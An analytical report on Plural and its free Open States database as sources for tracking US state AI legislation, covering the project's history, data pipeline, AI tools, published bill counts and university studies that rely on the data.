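# Plural Policy and Open States as a tracker of state AI legislation

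## What are Plural and Open States, and who runs them?

Plural is a commercial service for tracking legislation in the United States. Lobbyists, advocacy groups and corporate policy teams pay to search bills across states, get alerts when a bill moves, and read AI-written summaries of bills. Its bill data builds on Open States, a free database of state bills, votes and legislators. Volunteers began Open States in 2009, and Plural, then named Civic Eagle, took it over in 2021. SAI360, which sells compliance software, bought Plural in December 2025. Someone counting state AI bills may use only the free data, so it helps to know which of the two a figure comes from.

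The United States has no national register of state bills. Each legislature runs its own website, with its own layout and its own words for what happens to a bill. The volume is large: in June 2026 LegiScan, a competing service, was tracking 204,562 pieces of legislation from Congress and the fifty states in the current two-year cycle. (Plural advertises more than 200,000 state bills a year. That is about twice what LegiScan's figure implies, and may be a two-year total.)

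Legislatures' websites are also awkward to work with. Open States' *Open Legislative Data Report Card Methodology* took a point off states that published bills only in a proprietary format. It also criticized many legislatures for moving or removing pages when a new session starts, so that a saved link to House Bill 1 can lead to a different House Bill 1. In a later SoCal Linux Expo talk, *The Hellscape that is Scraping Legislative Data as an Open Source Project*, the maintainers mentioned one official source that they knew only from an IP address on a napkin.

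A state bill becomes an introduced bill when a legislator formally files it in one chamber. It normally goes to a committee, and most bills get no further. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes. The other chamber then goes through much the same steps, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. The governor can sign or veto the bill. It becomes an enacted law if the governor signs it or lets the deadline pass without acting, or if the legislature overrides a veto.

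All of this happens within a session, the period when a legislature meets. Governors or legislatures can also call special sessions. Some states with two-year cycles have carry-over, which lets unfinished bills continue into the second year, so a bill from January 2025 can become law in spring 2026. Anyone who keeps a tracker, a regularly updated list of bills on a subject and their status, has to decide which year such a bill belongs to.

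### From volunteer project to compliance software

The code repository for Open States, first called the Fifty State Project, dates to 26 February 2009, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. James Turk was then a developer at the Sunlight Foundation, a nonprofit that promoted open government. Turk later recalled on the Open States blog that there was a surge of programmers who wanted to do something civic but had little direction. A shared source of state legislative data gave them a task. The public website opened on 14 February 2013, covering all fifty states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, and Sunlight announced it in a press release, *'Open States' Connects You to any U.S. State Capitol and Lawmakers* (2013). By the end of its time at Sunlight, Open States was collecting data every day on more than 7,000 legislators.

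Then Sunlight closed its technical arm. The Sunlight Foundation's *Sunlight Labs update* (2016) described Open States as by far the most complicated and costly technical project the foundation ran. Sunlight handed the project, without charge or funding, to a group of former employees led by Turk, who had left the foundation the year before (Poynter, 2015). The members of the new team all had day jobs and kept the site running on small grants and donations.

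Several grants let Turk return to full-time work in 2020, but they were finite, and the pandemic pulled funders toward other causes. As Turk saw it, the options were to go back to working evenings and weekends, cut the service down, or, in the worst case, shut parts of it off. Civic Eagle got in touch around then. Damola Ogundipe and Yemi Adewunmi had founded the company in 2018, and its chief data officer, Jesse Mortenson, was already active in the Open States community. Plural explained that the company wanted to buy Open States because its software needed clean, reliable data and it could not handle the complexity of state records without help. The two sides announced the deal in February 2021, and Turk joined the company as director of public data. That year the team ran about four times as many scrapes a day as before, according to Open States (2021).

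Turk stayed for about a year. Open States' *Moving On* reports that Turk stepped down as project lead in the month of the project's thirteenth birthday, which puts the departure in early 2022. Mortenson, by then chief technology officer, took over strategy, and Rylie Johnson daily operations. The post also confirmed that Civic Eagle was in charge, as owner of the code repositories and the cloud servers behind the website, the API and the public data.

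Civic Eagle renamed itself Plural in February 2023. The company announced in Open States' *Coming in July* (2023) that it would move the free bill search to its own site that summer and drop the Open States name by the end of the year. In 2026 the download page was still headed "Open States Bulk Data", and Plural's *Introduction* to the technical documentation uses "Plural Open Data project (formerly Open States)" at the top and "Open States" further down. Most users still call it Open States, and this report does too.

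Plural's latest change of owner came on 1 December 2025, when SAI360 (2025) announced its purchase of Plural for an undisclosed sum. SAI360 belongs to STG, a private equity firm. SAI360 wanted Plural's AI models for legislative text to help companies anticipate new legal obligations. Neither SAI360's announcement nor Plural's own post about the sale mentioned Open States or open data.

### How one bill gets into the database

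North Carolina's Senate Bill 753 of 2017 dealt with how Franklin and Wake counties may deposit cash. The developers use it as a sample in their documentation, which makes its path easy to trace.

Open States first collects data with scrapers, programs that read a legislature's website and turn its pages into structured records. Each state needs several, and Open States' *Contributing to Scrapers* puts the total at around 200. North Carolina's bill scraper requests the legislature's list of Senate bills for the session and then opens each bill's page. A full run can take hours in a state with many bills or a slow website. If a legislature redesigns its pages, the scraper may fail until someone repairs the code.

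For each bill, the scraper writes a small file in JSON, a plain-text format made of labelled fields. Open States' *How to query and examine data file output created by scrapers* lists the fields, which include the session, the bill number and title, the sponsors, a dated list of actions, links to each version of the text, and the address of the page the data came from. The scraper saves votes in separate files.

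This common format makes bills from different states comparable. Each action has a description and a field for a standard classification. Some actions have no classification, and the developers' guide includes a query for finding them. A researcher who relies only on the classifications to identify enacted laws could miss a law whose final action lacks one.

Next, an import program compares the files with the main database. It adds new records, updates changed ones and leaves the rest alone. In a Florida run from the documentation, all 2,620 bills matched what was already in the database, while 21 vote records were new. The program also failed to match a few names, such as "Grant, M.", to any known legislator. According to the guide, developers can safely ignore those errors, but they may matter to someone studying how individuals voted.

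At this stage the database holds only a link to the bill's text. A separate program, described in Open States' *Text Extraction*, downloads the document and extracts the words so that people can search them. For Senate Bill 753 that meant converting a PDF. When a state switches from PDFs to web pages, the program produces empty files until a developer adds a rule for the new format. Text extraction is probably the weakest step in tracking AI legislation. Many bills that regulate AI have titles about insurance or elections, and a search for "artificial intelligence" cannot find the phrase in a bill's text if the program failed to extract it.

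Users can get finished records from the database in two ways. The first is the API, an interface that lets other programs request records one query at a time. According to Open States' *API v3 Overview*, a user who registers for a key can request a bill by state, session and number. The second is bulk data, which consists of complete files of bills and votes for a session.

### Coverage, terms and update schedules

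Plural's *Coverage* lists 53 legislative bodies: the fifty state legislatures with their 99 chambers, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and Congress. The paid product also covers state and federal regulatory agencies and more than 40 other countries. One of Plural's goals for 2023 was to expand the open data into Africa, but this did not happen on schedule. Plural blamed the work of handling new legislative districts and said the year was also very tough for startups.

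Nearly all the bulk data are dedicated to the public domain, and any exceptions are marked. Anyone may copy, change or sell the public-domain data, and Open States asks for credit but doesn't require it. The scraper code is licensed under GPL-3.0, which lets anyone run and modify it but requires people who distribute a modified version to share its source code.

How fresh the data are depends on the route, and the difference is large enough to affect a count:

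| Route | How often it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapers feeding the database | Several times a day in general; hourly in some places | Some legislatures publish only at set times or restrict automated visits |
| API | Draws on the database | A cap on the number of requests |
| Session files (CSV or JSON) | Monthly | Can miss weeks of activity |
| Full database copy | Through the month, usually a day or two behind the website | Meant for developers, with no promise that its structure will stay the same |

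The scraping frequencies come from Open States and from Plural, which promises on its help page to scrape every jurisdiction at least daily. But a researcher who downloads the session files in late February may get data that stops in late January, missing the weeks when legislators in many states file most of their bills. The files are better suited to studying finished sessions. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, has used them to assemble more than 1.4 million bills.

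### Who pays for the open data

In Open States' *Project Roadmap for 2023* (2023), Plural said it sells professional features to policy teams and uses the revenue to support its open data and free tools. It promised to keep the data, the scrapers and the existing public API open. Bill search and the tool for finding one's own legislators would stay free to use, but as part of Plural's proprietary software, so outsiders cannot copy their code.

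The roadmap also explained why a venture-funded company would give its data away, arguing that democracy is better served when residents and small groups can see what lobbyists see. Plural also has a practical reason, which may last longer. It needs the scrapers for its own product and would have to run them even if nobody else downloaded the data, and outside programmers repair some of them for free. Publishing the data probably costs little compared with collecting them.

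Turk argued for joining a company because earlier funding for Open States had not lasted. A foundation had paid for the project but then closed the department that ran it, and grants had also run out. In between, a few people had kept it going in their free time. A business whose customers needed the data every day seemed steadier to Turk than another round of grant applications.

An owner could still keep the scrapers running for paying customers but stop releasing the files, and would lose little revenue by doing so. The public-domain dedication protects copies that people already have, but it does not oblige anyone to publish new data. In 2021 the startup Civic Eagle stated its intent to become a permanent resource for the project, but it now answers to a compliance firm, which in turn answers to a private equity fund. The sale announcements don't mention Open States, so the new owner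 has made no promise about it there. This isn't evidence of a plan to close the project, since companies write such announcements for customers and investors.

Open States appears to have kept publishing data since the sale. An Open States page listed a full database copy for July 2026, seven months after the sale. The listing is decent evidence but not proof, because the page generates the link automatically, and early in a month the link can point to a file that does not exist yet. In August 2026, Plural's *Tools and API* still offered the API and bulk downloads for free.

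The terms for businesses have become more explicit. Turk's team chose not to ban commercial use, even after at least one startup took all the code and adapted it in private. In 2023 the company said it might add a paid tier to the API. By August 2026 it described the free API as being for "research and civic use" and sold a separate commercial API with higher limits and its own licence. The bulk files are in the public domain, with no separate terms for commercial use.

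The project's blog has had no new posts since the rebranding announcement of June 2023, and the team description on its website dates from the same year.

Volunteers at Chi Hack Night, a civic technology group in Chicago, have started to build a fallback called Govbot, which publishes legislative data as files anyone can copy in full. The group said it was motivated partly by the risk that companies stop hosting such services, as Google did with its Civic Information API. By December 2026, Govbot covered 56 jurisdictions, including every state. But it builds on Open States' work, and if Plural stopped repairing the scrapers, the volunteers would have to keep up with fifty changing websites themselves.

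## How does Plural track AI bills, and what has it reported?

People follow AI bills in Plural with the same tools they use for bills on housing or elections. Plural's staff have also sorted and counted AI bills and published the results in a blog series, "The AI Governance Watch". The April 2026 edition shows most clearly what Plural counts as AI legislation.

### Finding and following a bill

Plural's *Everything you need to know about Unlimited Bill Tracking* describes a search that accepts keywords and Boolean operators such as AND and OR. Someone interested in health insurers could search for bills containing both "artificial intelligence" and "prior authorization". By November 2026, the company's homepage, *AI-Native Legislative and Regulatory Tracking Software*, was advertising searches in plain English, with no operators to learn.

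Searching in plain English is easier, but a Boolean query is better for counting AI bills because the user writes the rule for which bills count, and anyone else can run the same query. With a plain-English request, the software sets part of that rule, and the user may not know how.

A saved search keeps running and sends an alert the first time a bill matches it. Users can also track individual bills and get an email when one goes to a committee, receives a new version or comes up for an important vote.

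Plural can look for similar bills once a user has found a relevant one. Plural's *AI-Powered Insights* describes a tool that finds bills with very similar text, including model bills, which are templates that legislators in several states can copy. A related tool, Global Bill Search, looks for similar bills in other jurisdictions. According to Plural's *AI Policy Tracker*, users can also find companion bills, where legislators file the same proposal in both chambers. This helps users avoid counting one proposal twice.

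### Summaries, topics and predictions

Plural's other AI tools are meant to save users from reading every result. The simplest writes a short summary of a bill within seconds. Plural's *How to create an AI-generated bill summary* lists seven jurisdictions where the tool does not work, including Congress, Massachusetts and Tennessee. On its November 2026 homepage, Plural promises a summary of every bill as it arrives, with links to the source text, so it may have since filled those gaps.

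Plural also assigns topics to bills automatically. Plural's *What are AI-detected bill topics?* explains that staff drew up a list of topics and applied them to bills from past sessions, and that a model learned from those examples how to label new bills. The model uses only the title and the official summary on the legislature's website, so it can miss an AI provision inside an insurance bill that a full-text search might find.

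The third tool, the momentum indicator, puts a blue icon beside bills that Plural expects to reach a vote of the full chamber. Plural trained the model behind it on past sessions, using the actions on each bill, whether it got a passage vote, and whether the executive signed it. The model flags a current bill if it is moving like earlier bills that reached a full-chamber vote.

Plural's *What's that blue pulse icon next to the "Track" button?* claims only that the indicator predicts whether a bill will come up for a vote by the end of the session. A flagged bill can still lose that vote, die in the other chamber or be vetoed. Legaltech Hub's directory entry, *Plural by SAI360*, describes the indicator more broadly, as gauging the likelihood of "legislative movement or enactment". Plural calls the feature experimental and advises against dismissing a bill because it lacks the icon. Its example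 is an empty "shell" bill that sits untouched all session and then passes on the last day with the whole budget inside.

Someone using Plural to compare AI bills across the country would have different tools in different states. Plural lists 24 states for automatic topics and 24 for momentum, but only 12 are on both lists. California, for example, has only momentum, and Tennessee has only topics.

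Plural has described testing its summaries but has published no error rates for them, or for topics or momentum. Its most candid account of the testing is *Summarizing Bills with Generative AI* (2023). In a first round of tests, Plural's policy experts judged AI summaries of bills, including three from Minnesota. Some summaries were good, but others mixed up existing law with the change the bill proposed. This mistake is easy to make because a bill that amends a statute often reprints the old text around the new words. But a model given only the new words lacks the context to explain them, since raising a minimum wage from $12 to $15 may change a single character. Plural then found a combination of models and prompts that caught "most of the changes", but did not say how many changes were missed.

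Plural later made a stronger claim, with no more evidence, when it announced Policy Analyzer, a separate summary tool. It cited internal testing and comparisons with ChatGPT and Gemini, and said the tool's summaries avoided the inaccuracies it had seen in ChatGPT's. It gave no figures, and the version of ChatGPT it described had no information from after September 2021. These tests are too old to show much about the current product, which may be considerably better.

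### What users get for free

Plural (2023) promised that individuals could search, track bills and subscribe to updates for free. By March 2026, according to Plural's *Plans*, a free account could track only five bills. Free users could search and read bills from Congress and all fifty states, but saved searches required a paid plan. The free account is therefore of little use for following AI legislation nationally, though it is enough for a resident who cares about one proposal.

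In November 2026, unlimited tracking cost $59 a month or $609 a year and didn't include the AI tools. The cheapest full plan with any of those tools cost $5,000 a year. The homepage listed no free plan, although Plural's *Plans & Pricing* had offered one in July. Plural may have dropped the free plan or just stopped advertising it on the homepage. The bulk data remains free.

### The AI Governance Watch

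The published figures come from a single spring, and the latest edition found is from April 2026. In it, Plural (2026) mentions a mid-March post and a separate explanation of its categories, but the site index Plural published in July lists neither of these, nor any later edition. Plural may have stopped the series or moved it to paying customers.

Many states with short sessions finish around the end of March, and in two weeks Plural recorded 19 new AI laws, raising its total for 2026 from 6 to 25. Another 27 bills had passed both chambers and could still become law. Plural also added 57 newly introduced bills from eleven states and Congress. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new state AI laws by 1 July.

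Plural sorted its whole collection of AI bills into eleven categories:

| Category | Total bills | Added in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting AI | 742 | 37 |
| AI in Government | 415 | 18 |
| AI Use Restrictions in the Private Sector | 287 | 17 |
| Regulated Content | 202 | 8 |
| Regulating AI Developers | 171 | 12 |
| AI in Healthcare | 162 | 2 |
| AI in Education | 141 | 5 |
| AI in Elections | 66 | 3 |
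| Promoting AI | 58 | None listed |
| Data Centers | 56 | 2 |
| Public Funding of AI | 41 | None listed |

The increases add up to 104, but Plural added only 57 bills, so bills can carry more than one label. A bill limiting how hospitals use AI, for example, could fit under restrictions, healthcare and the private sector. The new bills averaged about 1.8 labels each, assuming Plural did not relabel many older bills at the same time.

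For the same reason, the sum of the category totals, 2,341, counts labels rather than separate bills. The collection holds at least 742 bills, the size of the largest category. A rough estimate is 1,280, assuming older bills have as many labels as the new ones. Some of these bills are federal.

The categories probably don't come from the automatic topic tool. Plural names California, Michigan and New Jersey among the main sources of new AI bills that fortnight, and the tool's list of states includes none of them. More likely, staff applied the labels by hand or used another model. Without the rules they followed, an outsider cannot check why a bill counts as "restricting" AI.

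### Do legislators want to restrict AI?

The table lists 742 bills restricting AI and 58 promoting it, a ratio of almost 13 to 1. In the latest two weeks, 37 bills restricted AI and none promoted it. Legislators who write bills about AI are therefore much more likely to propose limiting the technology than helping it. This conclusion seems solid even if Plural mislabelled a fair number of bills.

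The bills overrepresent people who want a change, so the 13-to-1 ratio doesn't mean that legislators oppose AI by that margin. Companies can generally develop and sell AI without a law that permits it, so a legislator who is happy with the situation has no need to file a bill, while one who wants to forbid something usually needs one. Legislators can also file bills that have no chance of passing, and the same proposal may appear in several states or in both chambers.

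"Restricting" AI can also cover very different kinds of bills. A ban on AI-generated images of child abuse restricts AI, but many legislators who are enthusiastic about it would vote for such a ban. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) argued that the vast majority of the 1,000-plus state AI bills of 2025 were harmless, and gave these bans and study committees as examples. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (2026) found that most efforts went into practical problems, such as how state agencies should use AI and how to protect children. Neither piece analyses Plural's 742 bills, but both describe kinds of bills that could add to that count without being hostile to AI.

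The two labels also leave out at least 20 of the 57 new bills, more than a third. At most 37 went into the restricting category and apparently none into the promoting one.

### What counts as an AI law?

The 19 new laws came from seven states. Utah passed eight, Washington four, Idaho and Tennessee two each, and Colorado, New York and Oregon one each. Plural gives each a short description but does not show which categories it belongs to. By main subject, they fall roughly as follows:

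| Subject | Laws |
|---|---|
| Schools | Idaho S 1227; Utah HB 218, HB 273 and SB 267 |
| Chatbots and AI posing as therapists | Idaho S 1297; Oregon SB 1546; Tennessee SB 1580; Washington HB 2225 |
| Sexual images, including child abuse material | Utah HB 276 and HB 289; Washington SB 5105 |
| AI in health insurance decisions | Utah SB 319; Washington SB 5395 |
| Political advertising | Tennessee HB 1513 |
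| Defamation and personal identity | Utah SB 256 |
| Disclosure of AI-modified content | Washington HB 1170 |
| Developers of the most advanced models | New York S 8828 |
| The state's AI policy office | Utah HB 320 |
| Search warrants | Colorado SB 11 |

Almost any tracker of AI regulation would include Oregon SB 1546, which regulates AI companions, systems designed to simulate a friendship or romantic relationship with the user. The law exists because of the technology, and the companies that run these systems have to comply with it.

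New York S 8828 also clearly concerns AI. Plural describes it as establishing a framework of transparency, safety reporting and accountability for large developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. New York already had a law on this, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed as enacted on 16 March, before Plural's 19 laws appeared.

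The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act was to be amended under an agreement with the governor, in line with S 8828 and its Assembly counterpart, A9449. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) already included the expected changes in its January update. AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation* says the amendments were signed in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) cites law-firm alerts saying that the amendments align the act with California's law on frontier models, with effect from 1 January 2027. Its title mistakes Plural's 19 laws for 19 states.

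Plural can reasonably count S 8828 as a new law, since the governor signed a new bill. But New York already had a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which S 8828 amended. Someone who adds up laws over several years would count the RAISE Act twice, once when it passed and again when it was amended. Plural's description doesn't mention that S 8828 changes an existing law. The omission resembles the error from the 2023 summary tests, in which the model presented existing law as new, although a person may well have written this description.

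Utah HB 218 is further from what most people mean by regulating AI. It revises the content of an existing digital-skills course for grades 7 and 8 and ensures that the course covers AI literacy. This places requirements on schools but none on AI companies. Plural introduces all 19 laws as "regulating AI", but HB 218 would fit better on a list of laws that mention AI.

Colorado SB 11 concerns search warrants served on online platforms, including social media companies and AI platforms. It matters to AI companies that receive warrants, but it is mainly about police access to data. Plural describes the law in one line without explaining what it changes, so readers would have to open the bill to judge how much it has to do with AI.

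A weekly update on LexBlog (2026) uses a narrower rule than Plural. It covers state bills that affect private AI developers and users, but leaves out education, insurance, deepfakes, sexual material and several other subjects. That rule would remove at least ten of Plural's 19 laws. In two consecutive weeks around the same time, the update reported four new laws and then three more. Plural's broader list suits a company that wants to hear about anything touching AI, but its total is a poor measure of how many new duties AI developers face.

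Plural also interprets its numbers. It calls Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, a "skeptic of AI" and a leader in the push to regulate it, and notes that he had signed nine AI bills in 2026, eight of them in those two weeks. Readers can check the signatures against Utah's records, but calling Cox a skeptic is a judgement that the bills support only weakly. A governor who was keen on AI could also sign four of the eight recent bills. Three of them concern schools, including two that require students to learn about AI, and the fourth reorganizes offences involving AI-generated child abuse material.

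Utah also allows AI companies to ask the state to ease some of its rules for a limited time during supervised trials of new technology, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026). Cox may still be a skeptic, but speeches or vetoes might be better evidence of that than the number of bills he signed. That number also depends on how many bills the legislature sends him, and on whether it puts its AI rules into one large bill or eight small ones.

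## Who uses Plural's data to study AI legislation, and what have they found?

The best-documented users of Plural's data on AI bills are research groups at Brown University and the University of Denver. For their larger studies, both groups wrote their own rules for what counts as an AI bill, so their totals don't depend on Plural's eleven categories. Any gaps in the scrapers and text files behind Open States would still affect those totals.

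### Brown's early overview

Brown's work comes from its Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), which the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian directs. According to a Plural blog post, CNTR used Plural's software to find 610 state bills on AI, 114 of them about state governments' own use of the technology. CNTR wanted to see how well those 114 matched a memo on AI from the federal Office of Management and Budget. The post is undated, but the office sent agencies a memo on managing AI in March 2024, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), so CNTR's overview probably dates from later that year.

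CNTR used ChatGPT to pick out the 114 bills, then searched them for terms from the memo, mostly by keyword. For terms like "harmonization" and "governance bodies", the team asked ChatGPT, giving it some context. CNTR called the overview "quick and dirty", which seems fair. A bill can require agencies to coordinate their rules without using the word "harmonization", so a missing keyword is only weak evidence that the bill lacks a provision. Plural mentioned no error rate for ChatGPT's sorting, though CNTR published its code and methods for others to check.

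### Scoring 23 bills by hand

CNTR's next method, the AISLE framework, was slower. It is a questionnaire that people fill in after reading a bill, and CNTR's *Understanding AI Legislation* describes the first version. The yes-or-no questions include whether the bill requires an impact assessment and whether it defines algorithmic discrimination. CNTR grouped the questions into categories and treated a category as well covered if at least half the answers were yes.

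By March 2025 the team had scored 23 bills. Of these, 95% defined AI or automated decision systems, but only 30% defined anything related to generative AI. No bill covered every category well, and only one covered data protection well. The bills generally included little about workers. CNTR noted that many states deal with data privacy in separate bills, so the weak scores on data protection may not reflect a real gap in the law.

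State bills looked much more thorough than federal ones in CNTR (2025), with 68.8% of state bills covering at least half the categories well, compared with 14.2% of federal bills. But the paper lists only 16 state and 7 federal bills, so those percentages represent 11 bills and 1 bill. The choice of bills probably explains much of the difference. The state list includes Colorado's broad law on high-risk AI, while the federal list includes the Jobs of the Future Act and the Workforce for AI Trust Act, whose titles suggest much narrower aims.

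CNTR acknowledged that the 23 bills did not represent AI legislation as a whole and left out bills on facial recognition and surveillance. It also had few scorers, most with policy backgrounds, and hoped to have several people score each bill in future. The team thanked Plural for "generous access to legislative data".

### 1,804 bills from Open States

The largest Brown study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), also used Open States. It analysed the texts of 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, of which 1,564 were state bills (including those from Washington, D.C.) and 240 were from Congress. CNTR and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group, released the study in January 2026.

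A bill qualified only if it contained at least one keyword from a list that included "deep fake", "facial recognition" and "large language model". Any bill with the phrase "artificial intelligence" qualified, but most others needed several keywords, or many relative to their length. This excluded Arizona HB 2889, a bill about pornography that mentions facial recognition once. The researchers also removed about 89 budget bills, which cover too many subjects to compare with the rest, and all bills from Puerto Rico, because their tools could not handle Spanish.

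The rule is stricter about facial recognition than about AI, since a single passing mention of "artificial intelligence" is enough to include a bill. Some bills in the sample may therefore have little to do with AI. One of the researchers' examples of a health bill is Virginia SB 392, whose title is about keeping a licensed physician on duty in emergency departments.

Pham and colleagues then used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. It produced twelve topics, which the researchers merged by hand into seven clusters. A bill could belong to several clusters, and 45 bills didn't fit any topic well enough to count as a match.

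| Cluster | Bills | Share from states |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 | 92% |
| AI task forces | 531 | 77% |
| AI and education | 335 | 83% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 | 90% |
| AI and health | 189 | 90% |
| AI and law enforcement | 144 | 92% |
| Social media safety | 106 | 91% |

The result in the second row is probably the most useful for anyone who quotes totals of AI bills. Roughly 30% of the bills focus on task forces, which study AI and usually impose no requirements on the companies that make it. Plural has no category for task forces, so its published counts cannot show this.

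Because Open States supplies full texts, the researchers could also look for copying. They compared every bill with three model bills: one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), and one reportedly developed by the software company Workday. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in the bill. Two sentences were a close match if they scored at least 80% on a similarity measure based on how many edits separate them.

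*Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), a summary of the results, lists twelve bills that share substantial language with the Lawyers' Committee model, including the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. Four bills resembled ALEC's model. Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, and the researchers thought press coverage and opposition might have contributed. That is possible, but the numbers are tiny and the 2025 data stop in April.

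A match doesn't show who copied whom, either. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, yet four of the twelve matching bills date from that year. Legislators may have added the language later, since the study used only the latest version of each bill, or the people who wrote the model may have borrowed from earlier bills.

The researchers also mapped how definitions within a bill refer to one another. In the AI Civil Rights Act, which the ACLU endorsed, the definition of "process" refers to "personal data", which refers to "de-identified data", which refers back to "process". Loops like this can make it unclear what a law covers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has one, and data brokers have used their reading of its definitions to argue that parts of the act don't apply to them.

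Preparing the texts was much of the difficulty. Legislatures often mark changes to existing law with colored text or strikethroughs, and Pham and colleagues warned that programs may lose these marks when reading a PDF. Words a bill would delete could then look like words it would add.

### Brown's portal may not use Plural

CNTR opened the public AISLE portal on 2 March 2026, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation* (2026). At launch, CNTR had evaluated about 100 of the more than 5,000 bills in its library. Seventeen undergraduates and five graduate students evaluated the bills using a questionnaire that had grown to 158 questions. Each evaluated bill has a profile. The profile for Hawaii's HB 1782, on protecting minors from AI, shows that the bill focuses on data protection and would let people sue.

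The library's AI-related bills may have come from LegiScan, a competitor of Plural. Brown University (2026) named LegiScan as the source, while CNTR mentioned only "trackers and other sources". Nobody has explained the apparent switch. CNTR's earlier thanks to Plural are good evidence that it used Plural's data for the 2025 framework, but not that it did so for the portal.

The 5,000 bills are also a poor count of AI legislation. In the same announcement, CNTR put the number of AI-related bills over the previous three years at "over 1000". The library probably came from a broad search, and the students have read too few of the bills to show how many are about AI.

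### How the Denver tracker works

The University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) has explained its use of Plural in the most detail. It downloads the JSON session files, which include full text, and loads the 1.4 million bills into a local database. A program then searches the titles, and the full text where available, for about 128 word patterns.

Each matching bill goes into one of two tiers. Core bills are mainly about AI or a closely related subject, such as deepfakes or automated decision systems. Adjacent bills deal with AI as part of another subject, such as hiring. Keywords can only roughly separate the two. CAID's example of an adjacent bill is one that regulates AI diagnostic tools in healthcare, but that bill could easily contain "artificial intelligence", the most obvious keyword for a core bill.

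CAID tested the patterns on about 650 bills that people had classified by hand, and removed 36 patterns that were too general. These included "data", "bias", "token" and "temperature", which appear in many bills unrelated to AI. The test improved the tracker, but CAID has not published how often the remaining patterns flag an irrelevant bill or miss a relevant one.

Finally, CAID compares its results with NCSL's lists of AI legislation, matching bills by state and number. CAID's announcement, *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, presents this as a benchmark and says the method captures all the bills "that appear in both sources", which is true of any two lists. A useful benchmark would count the AI bills on NCSL's lists that CAID's patterns failed to find. The number of bills on NCSL's list is also uncertain, since CAID gives 3,502 in the announcement and about 2,600 on its tracker.

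The announcement reports 2,736 core bills since 2019, with 64 in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. The rise is large enough that a fair amount of misclassification wouldn't erase it, but the yearly figures don't seem to fit the total. Those three years account for only 1,049 bills, and CAID calls 657 nearly double the previous peak, so 2024 cannot have added many more than 300. That leaves over a thousand for the quiet years before 2022 and whatever part of 2026 the data cover. Perhaps the yearly counts leave out bills from two-year sessions.

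New York leads with 252 core bills, followed by California and Massachusetts with 158 each. Pham and colleagues found the same top three states using a different rule and a shorter period, which is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of keywords. But both teams used Open States texts, so if text extraction had failed in another state, both would have undercounted that state's bills.

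### What Denver found in Colorado

CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) used the tracker to count 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026. Of these, 38 were core bills, and 13 of those had become law.

Colorado had the most success with bills against deepfakes, enacting three that covered harassment, political advertising and intimate images. Two bills on algorithmic pricing failed, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed a third, which would have stopped landlords from using software to coordinate rents. Three bills to use AI against wildfires failed because of their cost.

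CAID concluded that bills tend to pass when they address a specific harm with identifiable victims, and to fail when they are broad or threaten organized business interests. The deepfake laws fit this pattern, but the sample is small and the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) is a big exception. It was the broadest of the bills, yet it passed in 2024 after legislators narrowed it. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened proposed replacing it, and legislators later introduced a replacement bill, as LexBlog reported.

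CAID's account of SB 25B-004, a law from the August 2025 special session, also appears inconsistent. In one place it says the law requires disclosure and impact assessments for automated systems, and in another it says the law delayed the Colorado AI Act from February to June 2026. Both could be true, but CAID may have described an early version of the bill and then the final one. It would help to read the law before using the Colorado findings.

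### Is the bill's stage really missing?

CAID takes its standard status labels from NCSL because, according to CAID, Plural's bulk data do not classify bills by stage, such as "in committee" or "enacted". The lack of these labels matters for any study of which AI bills succeed, though it is only partly a limitation of the data.

Open States labels individual actions rather than the bill as a whole. Its *Categorization* lists the labels, which include "introduction", "committee-passage", "passage", "executive-signature" and "became-law". Under the shared format in Open Civic Data's *OCDEP 6*, each action also includes the name of the body that took it. A researcher can therefore work out a bill's stage from its actions. For example, a program could first look for "became-law" or "executive-signature", then check whether both chambers had passed the bill, then whether one had, and so on.

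Unlabelled actions can cause errors. Governors also sign things that are not laws, such as appointments, so the program would have to check the type of legislation. It would need a separate rule for Nebraska, which has only one chamber.

Plural's customers can filter bills by statuses such as "Introduced", "Passed Upper" and "Became Law", which *Bill Status Definitions in Plural* lists. CAID is right that the free files have no equivalent. NCSL's status can fill the gap only for bills that NCSL lists. The action labels are another option, but they are easy to overlook, and Open States marks the documentation for the session files as "TBD" on its download page.

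### Policy teams and websites that repeat the counts

Outside universities, the ACLU is the clearest example of an organization that has used the data to study AI bills. Published examples from Plural's paying customers are harder to find. In its April 2026 post on AI laws, Plural advertised its product to government affairs teams, and Open States names activist groups and journalists among its intended users, but neither statement shows what anyone has done with the data. Companies have little reason to publish the research behind their lobbying, so many more may use the data than published work shows.

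Other researchers on the same subject use different data. Palacios Figueroa, Bryant and colleagues, in *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, relied on NCSL.

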